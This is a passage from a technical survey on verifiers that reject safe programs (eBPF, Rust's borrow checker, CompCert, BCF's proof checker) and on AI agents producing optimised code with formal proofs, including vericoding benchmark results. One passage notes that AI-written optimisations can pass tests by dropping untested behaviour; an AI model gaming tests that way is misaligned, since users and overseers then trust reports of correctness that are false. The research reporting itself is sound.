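| Trivet | 148 | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| R2C2 | 519 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 519 | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 519 | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had called the function with inputs it was never meant to receive, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32, it required identical results where refinement allows a difference. RustAssure's "refuted" column is even weaker evidence of a wrong translation, because the tool reports that two results look different without giving an input for which they differ.

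R2C2 took an average of 24 minutes and $3.05 per proof, although half of all decided cases took 13 minutes or less. Larger and more complex programs take much longer. The most expensive translation, which had three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours. Kim and colleagues also validated a Rust version of QOI, an image compression library with 312 lines of C. Its reading function took 12.6 hours and its writing function took 7. A person also had to state which inputs each of the 519 programs expects, such as a list that is never empty, so the source program alone was not quite a complete specification.

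### AI-written optimisations

Tests are a weak check on AI-written optimisations, because a model can make code faster by dropping behaviour that the tests don't cover. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one test-based optimisation system had accepted. Automatic validators, by contrast, can reject correct code. Ye and colleagues also report that the validator Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from LLM-Vectorizer, a tool that uses an AI model to rewrite loops so that they process several elements at once.

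In one experiment, an AI agent had to write a faster version of a Lean function and prove that the two versions are equal on every valid input. It succeeded for 156 of 189 functions. One original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both taking and skipping each element, which can need 2ⁿ steps for n elements. The agent's version used a table instead, which needs about n² steps, and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The proof needed a lemma connecting every table entry to the original recursion. Most gains were much smaller, and the median speed-up across all 189 functions was 12%.

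The other 33 functions keep their original code. Lean does not report whether a failed rewrite was wrong or only lacked a complete proof, and some of these functions may have had little room for improvement, so their number does not give a false rejection rate. The number also depends on how long the agent tries. After the first round, 54 functions had no faster version, and one fresh attempt at each produced faster versions of 21 of them.

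Ye and colleagues then had agents translate real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and optimise 17 of them. The agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which made the applications about 12% faster on average than the unoptimised Lean versions. The optimised applications were still nearly seven times slower than the originals, so moving to Lean, which supports these proofs, slowed them far more than the proved optimisations sped them up. The evidence that the Lean versions match the original programs comes only from tests.

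A validator can also affect what the generator attempts. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes an AI model trained to imitate Wyvern, a conventional optimiser that postpones computations until the program needs their results. Alive2 verified that the model's rewrites preserved the programs' meaning. But the model made fewer changes than Wyvern, and the programs it optimised took nearly twice as long to run on average, although about one in ten ran faster. The paper attributes the smaller number of changes to training under verification, which favours leaving code alone over a risky change. A rejection rate would not reflect this lost speed, because the model never proposed the missing optimisations.

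## Rejected safe programs in the Linux kernel and in Rust

Few programmers use Dafny or Lean at work, but every eBPF program must pass the Linux kernel's verifier before it runs, and every Rust program must pass a borrow checker before it compiles. Both checkers reject some safe code. Because both are widely used, public repositories and forums record how developers dealt with these rejections.

### How the eBPF verifier explores a program

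The verifier works on bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from C or Rust source. Gbadamosi and colleagues describe how it simulates a program one instruction at a time, recording whether each register holds a number or a pointer and which values it may have. At a branch whose outcome it can't predict, it follows one side and saves the other for later. The test also narrows the range of possible values on each side. If a register lies in [5, 15] and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the range becomes [11, 15] if the test succeeds and [5, 10] if it fails.

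The verifier keeps several descriptions of each number, five in the kernel version studied in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026). Four are intervals that bound the number's signed and unsigned values, over all 64 bits and over the lower 32. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6.

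Each branch can double the number of paths. To limit them, the verifier abandons a path if its state at a checkpoint is covered by an earlier, fully checked state. The verifier handles an ordinary loop by simulating every pass. Loops that contain branches are difficult because the states tend to differ from one pass to the next, so the verifier can abandon few paths.

The verifier rejects a program if it has simulated a million instructions without finishing. According to *SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024), a program loaded by an unprivileged user may have at most 4,096 instructions. Harmless programs can exceed the million-instruction limit. Vishwanathan and colleagues constructed two that the verifier rejected: a loop of three instructions that runs 350,000 times, and a series of 18 branches with 262,144 possible paths.

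### Reworking safe programs to get them accepted

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the commit histories of popular eBPF projects, including the networking system Cilium, for changes that developers had made because of the verifier. They found 72 such commits and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

| Workaround | Cases |
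|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeds the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Restructuring code so that the verifier keeps track of a value | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewriting standard functions | 1 |

The cases add up to 74, probably because they include two problems from the research systems BMC and Electrode, which Jia and colleagues discuss alongside the commits.

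BMC speeds up Memcached, a data cache, by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needs only two eBPF programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing ones, but its developers had to split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limits. The seven programs call one another in sequence and pass data through shared storage, which can slow them down. Even then, the parts that loop over a packet's contents had too many branches. They already checked the packet's bounds correctly, but the developers also had to restrict how much data BMC could handle. (The kernel has since raised the limit.)

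In several of the compiler cases, the code is correct both in C and after compilation. In one Cilium program, a field holds a pointer to the packet, although the kernel's interface declares it as a 32-bit integer. LLVM copied the field with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the next memory access through it. Cilium's developers wrote the load in assembly language so that LLVM would not change it. Many eBPF programs pass only at optimisation level 2, because the verifier expects the kind of bytecode the compiler produces at that level.

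Some workarounds make the source worse. In another Cilium program, two branches jumped to the same policy check, and the verifier stopped treating a variable as a pointer. The developers got the program accepted by giving each branch its own copy of the check. A later maintainer who doesn't know the reason could easily merge the copies again.

One kernel's verifier may reject a program that another's accepts. Linux's promise not to break users' software excludes eBPF, and *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels do break existing programs. Cilium's developers also once had to work around a verifier bug that Linux had already fixed, because some of the older kernels they supported lacked the fix.

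The 72 commits don't give a false rejection rate, because Jia and colleagues looked only for rejected programs and didn't count those that passed the first time. The sample also omits what may be the most serious cases, in which developers gave up on a design or never tried it because they knew the verifier's limits. Such cases usually leave no commit in the repository.

### How many rejections are false

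Zheng and colleagues started from rejections instead of fixes. They collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and could reproduce 235. In 191 of these, the repair changed the program's source, and they classified them all as program bugs. The other 44 (19% of the 235) were rejections of correct source. The compiler caused 18 of them, the environment 14 and the verifier itself 12.

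The true share of false rejections in this sample may be higher than 19%. A change to the source doesn't prove that there was a bug, since developers also edited the programs in the Rex study, which were already safe. In the largest group of supposed bugs, with 24 cases, the program used a number as an offset or length without an explicit limit. Some of those numbers may have been in range for a reason that the verifier couldn't detect. The kernel's tests also include deliberately incorrect programs, which makes false rejections look rarer than they are for working developers.

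It is hard to tell the cases apart from the verifier's messages. Almost half of the rejections returned EINVAL, a general error code for an invalid argument, and the most common message had nine different causes among the program bugs alone. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that reads the verifier's log and reports where in the program the fact needed for verification was lost. They then gave AI models 75 rejected programs to repair. A repair counted only if the repaired program passed both the verifier and tests of its behavior.

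Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 programs at the first attempt when given the raw log and 38 when given bpfix's report. GLM 5.2 went from 28 to 38. Neither was among the strongest models of the time, so the totals are weak evidence of what AI could achieve in 2026. The improvement is more informative because only the explanation given to each model changed. Part of the difficulty of repairing a rejected program therefore comes from how the rejection is reported rather than from undecidability.

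### Branches that no run can take

Compiled programs often contain dead branches, such as an error check that an earlier check has made redundant. If the verifier doesn't recognise a branch as dead, it examines the code there and may reject the program for an error that can't happen.

Vishwanathan and colleagues trace one source of such rejections to contradictions between the five descriptions of a number. Suppose a register's interval is [0, 15], but its bits show that it is exactly 15. At the test r ≤ 10, an older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. No number satisfies both descriptions, which proves that the branch can never run. The verifier instead reset the register to "any value" and kept analyzing the branch. In one production incident linked to this kind of fault, machines rejected valid Cilium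 programs after a reboot, and a whole cluster lost its network connections.

The proposed fix tests whether any number satisfies all five descriptions at once. Comparing their smallest and largest values isn't enough. For example, if the interval is [1, 5] and the bits allow only multiples of 8, there are allowed numbers below and above the interval but none inside it. A new operation finds the next number after 1 that the bits allow, which is 8. Since 8 is greater than 5, the branch is dead. Linux has adopted this operation.

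To test the full remedy, Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote five safe programs, each with an error on a dead branch. The standard verifier rejected all five, and the modified one accepted them. The modified verifier also accepted the programs with the long loop and the 18 branches after simulating only ten instructions, because the loop and the branches lay on dead paths. But on 5,563 existing configurations from the kernel's tests and Cilium, it reached the same verdicts as the standard verifier, and checking took about 1.5% longer on average.

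This result is weak evidence about how often dead branches cause false rejections. Of the 5,563 configurations, 1,514 were tests that the verifier is supposed to reject, and it had already accepted the rest, so there were no false rejections for a better verifier to remove. Such a collection can show that the change does no harm, but measuring the benefit requires programs that developers wrote and couldn't load.

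### Proofs from outside the kernel

BCF, the extension that lets the kernel accept a program on the strength of a solver's certificate, has had a test on rejected programs. Hao Sun illustrates how it works with a short program, which amounts to the following for a 32-bit number w:

```
w := w >> 31          (copy the sign bit into all 32 bits)
w := w & -134         (bitwise "and")
if w > -1:     exit
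if w ≠ -136:   exit
read a register that has no value yet
```

After the first line, w is either 0 or −1. After the second it is either 0 or −134, so it can never be −136 and the program never reaches the last line. The verifier correctly computes the interval [−1, 0] for the first step. But the "and" operation acts on individual bits, and the verifier records each bit as unknown without tracking that they are all equal. Since −136 is −134 with one bit cleared, the verifier can't exclude it, so it examines the last line and rejects the program.

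The kernel then builds a formula for the bad case, using only the instructions that affect the failed check. As with the 800-byte buffer, a solver outside the kernel proves that this case is impossible. Once the kernel has checked the proof, it drops the path and resumes the verifier. This proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, about twenty times as much as the proof for the buffer.

Proof-Carrying BPF, which Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte presented in 2026, does most of this work when the program is compiled. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the checks that will fail, and stores proofs for them in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver, but the compiler's copy presumably has to follow the same steps as the kernel's verifier, which changes often. Both systems use proofs only where the ordinary analysis fails. An earlier project,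 ExoBPF, also applied proof-carrying code to eBPF. Cai and colleagues report that its proofs became very large and the project ended.

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, or 79%. The 512 are less varied than 512 separate programs would be. Starovoitov (2025), in *Re*, pointed out that many of the failures among the roughly 1,500 compiled files in the project's repository were similar. Sun's reply, also titled *Re* (2025), explains that some of the 1,588 files were compiled from the same source with different settings. Sun reached 512 by removing files that matched another in the number of instructions and states the verifier had analysed, so several versions of one source program can remain.

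Cai and colleagues later loaded all 1,588 files, and the kernel accepted 1,226, or 77%. Either figure is good evidence that proofs can get many rejected programs accepted, but neither shows how many different weaknesses of the verifier the proofs overcome. Sun had tried to sort the failures by their error messages but found too many kinds.

The proofs range from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes. Sun's (2025) *bpf: Add bcf_checker top-level workflow* sets a hard limit of "8M", which is about 8.4 megabytes if M means 2²⁰ bytes. The largest proof would then be at the limit, and some of the remaining failures could be programs whose proofs were too long. Checking is rarely slow, with a median time of 110 microseconds even for the slowest 1.4% of proofs.

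BCF is less suited to programs that exceed the million-instruction limit, the largest group in the Rex study. It can reduce the verifier's work by ruling out impossible paths, but the verifier must still simulate the possible ones. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificates contain loop invariants, so the kernel only has to check each invariant instead of simulating every pass through the loop. So far the prototype handles only some eBPF programs. The eBPF Foundation describes a run-time alternative, ePass, which adds an instruction counter to the program and stops it safely if it runs too long.

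### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

BCF makes the verifier more precise, but the kernel's safety then depends on BCF's checker as well as the existing verifier. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while building Keel, a verified replacement for it.

One bug left a type of proof step unchecked, so the kernel accepted any equation in those steps. They are common in legitimate proofs, making up 7.2% of all the steps for 361 of the files that Sun had used to evaluate BCF. Six other bugs were in rules that are not valid for computer arithmetic, four were missing checks, and two were memory errors in the checker's code.

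One of the invalid rules simplifies comparisons between products. For ordinary integers, y·a < x·a is true exactly when a is not 0, x and y differ, and "y < x" has the same truth value as "a > 0". This equivalence fails for signed 8-bit numbers. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64·2 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0, so the comparison is true. The simplified version is false, because a is positive but 64 is not less than 0. Since the rule equates a true statement with a false one, it can be used to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used it to write a 13-step certificate that "proves" any safety condition, but Keel rejects it.

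Keel reaches the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files. It is 1.3 times as fast in total but uses slightly more memory. Its stronger guarantee required long proofs about its C code. AI tools, including Claude Code, helped write the code and the proofs, and Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the AI's work. Keel's users must still trust the C compiler, the model of C used in the proof, and the part of the verifier that builds the formulas.

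The ordinary verifier has become harder to trust as well. Lim and Han measured its growth from 5,245 lines in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024, and attribute much of it to new eBPF features. Of 41 eBPF vulnerabilities reported between 2010 and 2023, 28 concerned memory safety. Most Linux distributions now turn eBPF off for unprivileged users, and Sun's patches enable BCF only for privileged ones. In practice, the verifier mainly catches mistakes by users the system already trusts, so its record is weaker support for running code from an untrusted generator than its design suggests.

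Jia and colleagues propose removing the verifier. In their system, Rex, developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust. The Rust compiler checks memory and type safety, and run-time mechanisms enforce the remaining safety properties, such as a timer that stops programs that don't finish. Developers then have to satisfy only the compiler's rules, not the verifier's as well. Lim and Han object that this requires trusting a Rust toolchain of about 1.6 million lines instead of the verifier, and that the kernel could no longer check a program itself and would have to rely on a signature. Rust's compiler also rejects some safe programs.

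### A safe function that the borrow checker rejects

In Rust, code can borrow a value that another part of the program owns by creating a reference to it. A value may have many read-only references or one that permits changes, but not both at once. The borrow checker enforces this rule, which prevents one part of a program from changing or freeing data that another part is still reading.

The following function looks up entry 22 in a table and adds it if it is missing:

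```
fn get_or_insert(map: &mut HashMap<u32, String>) -> &String {
    match map.get(&22) {
        Some(v) => v,
        None => {
            map.insert(22, String::from("new"));
            &map[&22]
        }
    }
}
```

If the entry exists, `get` returns a reference to it, and the function passes this reference to its caller. If not, `get` returns `None` and the function inserts an entry, which is safe because no reference into the table is in use.

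The borrow checker rejects the insertion. It works out where in the program each borrow must remain valid. Because the function may return the reference from `get`, that borrow must last until the function ends. The checker applies this requirement from the call to `get` onwards, before the two cases separate. It therefore treats the table as borrowed in the `None` case too, and doesn't allow changes to it there.

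A programmer can check whether the entry exists before borrowing it, but this searches the table twice when the entry is present. The `entry` function in Rust's standard library needs only one search, but it takes ownership of the key, so if the keys are strings, the program may have to copy one even when the entry already exists.

Polonius, an analysis that Niko Matsakis proposed in 2018, would accept the original function. At each point in the program, it determines which borrows the references still in use could have come from. In the `None` case, none of those references comes from the call to `get`, so the function can safely change the table. The first version of Polonius was too slow for general use, and Rust's developers began building a simpler, less precise one. In 2025 the stable compiler still rejected the function. The simpler version was available only in experimental builds,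 and the project aimed to make it ready for release. The eBPF verifier is limited for much the same reason, since it could also be more precise if its checks were allowed to take longer.

### Unsafe blocks

Rust programmers can also mark a block of code as unsafe. Inside the block they may follow raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track, and call functions whose safety the compiler can't establish. The ordinary rules for references still apply, but the programmer must ensure that these additional operations are safe.

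One standard example is a function that splits an array into two halves and returns a mutable reference to each. This is safe because the halves don't overlap. But the borrow checker doesn't track positions in an array, so if the function borrows each half directly, the checker treats this as borrowing the whole array twice and rejects it. Rust's standard library implements the function with an unsafe block, and programs don't need an unsafe block of their own to call it.

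The Rust Foundation found in May 2024 that, of about 127,000 published packages with a significant amount of code, 19% used the `unsafe` keyword and 34% directly called another package that did. Most uses of `unsafe` were calls to existing code in other languages, such as C.

In 2020, Boqin Qin and colleagues examined the reasons for 600 unsafe uses sampled from well-known Rust projects. The most common purpose was to reuse existing code, at 42%. Another 22% were for speed, for instance to skip a run-time check, and 14% were to share data between threads in ways the compiler forbids. So only some unsafe code is a response to a false rejection. When Rust calls a C library, for example, the compiler has no Rust source to check, so a more precise borrow checker would make no difference.

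These counts also miss most of what programmers do to satisfy the borrow checker. A programmer whose linked data structure fails the check can store all its elements in one array and refer to them by index instead of by reference. The new version has no unsafe code, so it counts as ordinary safe Rust, even if it took longer to write and has to check an index at every access. The borrow checker also no longer detects an index that refers to a deleted element. As with eBPF, the published code usually doesn't show the design the programmer first wanted.

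## Speed and design freedom in checkable code

Satisfying a checker can make a program slower. A Rust programmer whose linked structure fails the borrow check may store it in an array instead, which adds an index check to every access. But passing a checker can also make a program faster, because it can skip run-time tests for errors that a proof has ruled out.

A single rule can have both effects. In Rust, while one reference can change some data, no other reference may access it. This rules out many designs that rely on aliasing, or several pointers to the same memory. In C, for example, a cache can keep each entry both in a hash table, for quick lookup, and in a linked list ordered by last use, to find the oldest entry. Code can change the entry through either structure, which Rust's ordinary references don't allow.

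The same rule helps the optimiser. In the loop that stored g·i + 3 at each position of an array, GCC read g only once, on the unproved assumption that writing to the array never changes g. A Rust compiler can rely on that assumption because no other reference can reach the array during the loop.

### Array bounds checks in Rust

Rust tests array accesses at run time unless the compiler can tell that they are in range. This loop adds up the first n elements of an array:

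```
for i in 0..n:
    s := s + a[i]
```

Each test is a comparison whose outcome the processor nearly always predicts correctly. matklad's main hypothesis in *bounds-check-cost* is that the tests themselves therefore take almost no time, but that they can block other optimisations. The most important of these is vectorisation, in which the processor adds several elements with one instruction. If n might exceed the array's length, the loop must be able to exit early on any pass, and compilers often can't vectorise such a loop.

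A programmer can assert before the loop that n is at most the length of the array. The compiler can then drop the tests inside the loop, as a forum answer in *Is bound checking the only runtime cost of Rust?* explains for two arrays of equal length. The program then runs one test instead of n. If a deductive checker has proved the condition for every caller, the program needs no test.

Rust programmers can also skip the test without a proof by calling `get_unchecked` in an unsafe block. *Safer at Any Speed* describes this as a common way to gain speed. If the index is out of range, the program can read memory outside the array. A proof that the index is in range would make the same call safe.

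Removing bounds checks may speed up large applications only slightly. Readyset's *How much does Rust's bounds checking actually cost?* (2022) tested the database company's own production software and found that bounds checks had a negligible effect on its speed. The developers of rav1d, a Rust version of the video decoder dav1d, found it 3.8% slower than the original. It was still 3% slower when they modified the Rust compiler to leave out bounds checks, so the checks accounted for less than one percentage point. Proving indices in range to gain speed is therefore probably worthwhile only in a few heavily used loops.

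### CompCert against GCC

CompCert's developers must prove each optimisation correct or validate its results, so CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) compares CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, but 7% slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2.

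Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2.0 at level 2. They timed 29 small programs on an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor and also ran six larger programs from the SPEC CPU2026 benchmark suite. Converted to CompCert's running time divided by GCC's, their results are:

| Program | Use | CompCert time ÷ GCC time |
|---|---|---|
| 29 small programs, average | Mixed | 1.26 |
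| SQLite | Database | 1.01 |
| Zstd | Compression | 1.39 |
| NAB | Molecular modelling | 1.52 |
| LBM | Fluid simulation | 1.54 |
| TeaLeaf | Heat conduction | 1.59 |
| Neutron | Particle transport | 2.19 |

The figures for the larger programs come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little, but the range is too wide to be noise. SQLite slowed very little, while the scientific simulations took at least 50% longer. They spend much of their time in regular loops over arrays, where GCC's additional optimisations probably help most. The average gap was 12% in 2009 and 26% in 2026, but the processors and test programs also differed, so the increase doesn't show that CompCert has fallen behind.

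Much of the gap may come from optimisations that could be proved correct but that nobody has yet verified for CompCert. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) describes adding one such optimisation, which turns certain recursive calls into loops. It cut the running time of a list-processing procedure from 2.16 to 1.76 seconds on an x86-64 machine and from 6.6 to 5.7 seconds on a simple RISC-V processor. Both new times matched those of GCC at optimisation level 2. The procedure suited this optimisation especially well, so the result is weak evidence of how much whole programs would gain.

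GCC at level 2 is also not always the right baseline. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that some developers of safety-critical software turn off nearly all compiler optimisations to make certification easier. Switching to CompCert can make their code faster. *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes a 2018 report from the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, in which the calculated processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with MTU's conventional compiler. MTU based this figure on worst-case running times, which engineers must plan for in a real-time system.

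### Verified cryptography

In cryptography, verified code is often as fast as the best unverified code. EverCrypt combines C code from the verified library HACL* with verified assembly. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* reports that by 2021 EverCrypt could match the speed of the hand-tuned code in OpenSSL, the standard unverified library.

Portable C and processor-specific assembly can differ in speed even if both are verified. Fiat Cryptography generates C code for elliptic-curve arithmetic and a proof that the code is correct. AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, used this code for X25519 key exchange and Ed25519 signatures. Amazon Web Services (2024) then replaced it with assembly that accounts for differences between processors. The new code comes from s2n-bignum, a library whose functions have proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light.

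Processors vary enough that s2n-bignum offers two verified versions of X25519. On a recent Arm processor, the first takes 26.7 microseconds and the second takes 19.3. On a typical x86 processor, the first is faster, at 30.1 microseconds against 38.1. A library that aims for the best speed on both therefore has to verify the same function twice.

Proofs also make it safer to use code that people can't easily review. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* describes an implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers. Its Arm assembly is rearranged to run faster by a tool called SLOTHY. The developers prove the resulting code correct in HOL Light, so nobody has to trust SLOTHY, however aggressively it optimises. The new implementation is 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous ones on Amazon's Graviton processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast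 on x86. These gains come from the new code, not from the proofs, but Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) argues that verification makes such optimisation "fearless".

A verified replacement may be little or no faster than the original. Amazon Web Services' *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a new Arm version of an encryption method that was too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. For a typical input of 512 bytes, the new version ran about as fast as the original or slightly faster.

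Verifying existing code doesn't have to change its speed. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used an AI agent to verify two Rust libraries without altering any executable code. For one of them, chacha20, the proof covers only the portable version. The versions that users choose for speed, which use SIMD instructions to process several values at once, remain unverified.

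These libraries show that verified code can run at top speed, but they are unusual. Cryptographic functions are short, have exact mathematical specifications and run so often that companies pay experts to tune them for each processor. Experts rarely tune an ordinary web service or control program this way, whether or not it is verified.

### Message passing in seL4

A microkernel such as seL4 runs drivers and file systems as separate programs, which must constantly exchange messages through the kernel. Its speed is usually measured in processor cycles per message. According to seL4's *Performance* page, the developers aimed to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. They now describe seL4 as 2 to 10 times faster than any other microkernel on key benchmarks.

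Separate measurements on the Arm Cortex-A53 processor core fit that range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *safeL4*, measured 249 cycles for a seL4 message on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. L4Re's *Performance Overview* gives 691 cycles for its own unverified microkernel on an NXP board with the same core. The ratio of 2.8 is only approximate because the boards and benchmark programs differ.

Comparisons between unmatched measurements can easily mislead. Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* lists 301 cycles for the 32-bit seL4 kernel on an Intel Core i7-4770 in 2013, but the seL4 page listed 790 for the 64-bit kernel on the same processor in November 2026. Together, the move from 32 to 64 bits and 13 years of other changes affected the result about as much as the choice of kernel did on the Cortex-A53.

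The 2026 figures also depend on GCC, an unverified compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* reports that when developers adapted seL4 for CompCert, a verified compiler, the compiled kernel was too slow. seL4's speed therefore shows that a proof about C code need not slow a kernel down, but extending the guarantee to the compiler did slow seL4 down.

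seL4 and L4Re use hardware to keep programs out of each other's memory, so each message involves switching the processor's mode and memory map. In safeL4, Xu and colleagues avoid these switches by requiring drivers and system services to be written in safe Rust. Because the compiler checks these programs in advance, they can share one address space and call each other like ordinary functions. On the Raspberry Pi, a call took 32 cycles, compared with 249 in seL4, and a reply took 12, compared with 268. Across the benchmarks, safeL4 was 1.91 times as fast on average, although it allocated memory more slowly because of its finer-grained locking.

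Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they ran SQLite, an existing application written in C. Rust's compiler can't check C code, so SQLite still had to reach the kernel through system calls, and safeL4 outperformed seL4 by only 14.3%. safeL4 also offers a weaker guarantee than seL4. It has no proof that its kernel meets its specification, it depends on the Rust compiler, and 15% of the kernel is unsafe code.

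### AI models that optimise code under proof

Wang and colleagues also used AI agents to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to speed up the compiled programs while preserving the compiler's correctness proof. It added three proved optimisations. One, instruction scheduling, swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Halfway through a swapped pair, the original and optimised programs have executed different instructions, so the proof has to allow for this difference and show that the programs agree again once both have executed the pair.

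The 29 small programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert, which closes slightly more than half the gap with GCC. However, the agent had tuned the compiler on these same programs, so the gain on other software could be smaller. Compiling took about twice as long as before, mainly because of the move to Lean. Two weaker models achieved gains of 5% and 2.3% without adding any proved optimisation. They mostly changed the rules for when to apply existing optimisations, and such rules need no proof of their own if the optimisation is correct wherever the compiler applies it.

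The proof system may have affected the speedup the agent achieved. Given the same time on the original Rocq version, GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.3%. It fully built and proved 40 variants there, compared with 106 in Lean, so it had fewer candidates to measure. Wang and colleagues ran only one campaign per model in each system, so chance or differences between the two code bases could also explain the result.

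A design that makes a proof easy can be slow. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write distributed key-value stores with Rocq proofs, then used five Google Cloud machines to compare them with verified stores written by human experts. Several of the experts' stores represent the data as a function from keys to values. This is easy to reason about, but every write wraps the old function in a new one, so a later read may have to pass through thousands of layers. The agents used structures such as balanced trees, in which a read takes only a few steps. The agents' stores handled up to three times as many operations per second as the experts' stores.

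The need for a proof may also have helped the agents find a faster design. In one case, an agent couldn't finish a proof that treated the whole store as one object, so it gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into simple cases. But a proof alone doesn't select for speed. When Agarwal and colleagues stopped giving the agents performance measurements, the agents kept the first design they could prove, and the complete system's stores were on average 1.42 times as fast as these. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes a pipeline that also checks for speed, keeping a model's rewrite only if Alive2 proves it correct and the estimated number of processor operations falls.

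Some of the faster Lean functions that agents wrote for Ye and colleagues depend on facts that a test suite couldn't establish. One original function counts how often each element occurs in a list, then looks for one that makes up more than half of it. The agent's version stops as soon as any count passes half the list's length. The agent proved as a lemma that two different elements can't both exceed half, so stopping early is correct. The new version ran 3.74 times as fast on an AMD EPYC 9654 processor.

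Ye and colleagues also explain how a proof could justify code that works only for certain inputs, such as sorted lists. The agent proves that the fast version agrees with the original whenever the input meets the required condition. The program can then test the condition at each call and use the original if the condition doesn't hold. If every caller guarantees the condition, the program needs neither the test nor the original.

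Requiring exact equality with the original can also rule out useful changes. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so an agent can't prove the two sums equal even if the user would accept either. Ye and colleagues suggest instead proving that the difference stays within a stated limit, but someone would then have to choose a limit that doesn't permit real errors.

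None of these experiments shows whether the agents would have produced faster code without the proof requirement. Agarwal and colleagues compared their stores only with other verified ones, and Ye and colleagues leave matched runs with and without proofs to future work. A proof requirement may lead a model to make fewer changes, as the model in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* did compared with the conventional optimiser it imitated. But that optimiser was hand-written and the model was trained, so the proof requirement may account for only part of the difference.

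## Controlled tests of AI models asked for code with proofs

Researchers measure how well AI models satisfy a verifier by giving them a fixed set of programming tasks and counting the answers the verifier accepts. Unlike records of finished projects, these experiments include the failures. The acceptance rates below are shares of tasks unless stated otherwise, and they depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets and what it is given besides the task.

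### Dafny, Verus and Lean in 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early experiment. The team collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean giving a model a formal specification and having it write both the program and its proof. On most tasks, they gave each of nine models five attempts and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure.

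Together, the nine models solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks. These combined rates are higher than any single model's because they count a task as solved if any model succeeded in any attempt, with up to 45 attempts in total on most tasks and up to 90 on one difficult set. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, with 67.5%, and GPT-5 did best in Verus and Lean, with 30.9% and 17.9%.

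Several differences between the languages probably contributed. Dafny's integers are mathematical and never overflow. Verus checks Rust code, so the model must also prove that every result fits its machine type, and must not confuse types that exist only in specifications with types that exist at run time. An accepted Verus program therefore has a stronger guarantee than the equivalent Dafny program. Verus is also newer, so models had fewer examples to learn from.

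In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also note that a person working in Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their models saw it only five times per task.

The combined rates for individual sources show that the ranking of Verus and Lean is not fixed:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
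|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programming exercises | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Verina, short verification tasks | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS, Python programming problems | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy functions, simple specifications | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| NumPy functions, Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| BigNum, arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
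| All tasks, including two further sources | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |

The tasks with Hoare triples, which combine a precondition, a program and a postcondition, rely on a Lean feature that was new at the time. They make up a quarter of the Lean tasks, and without them Lean's combined rate would be about 33%. So some of the difference between languages came from what the models had seen in training, which can change quickly.

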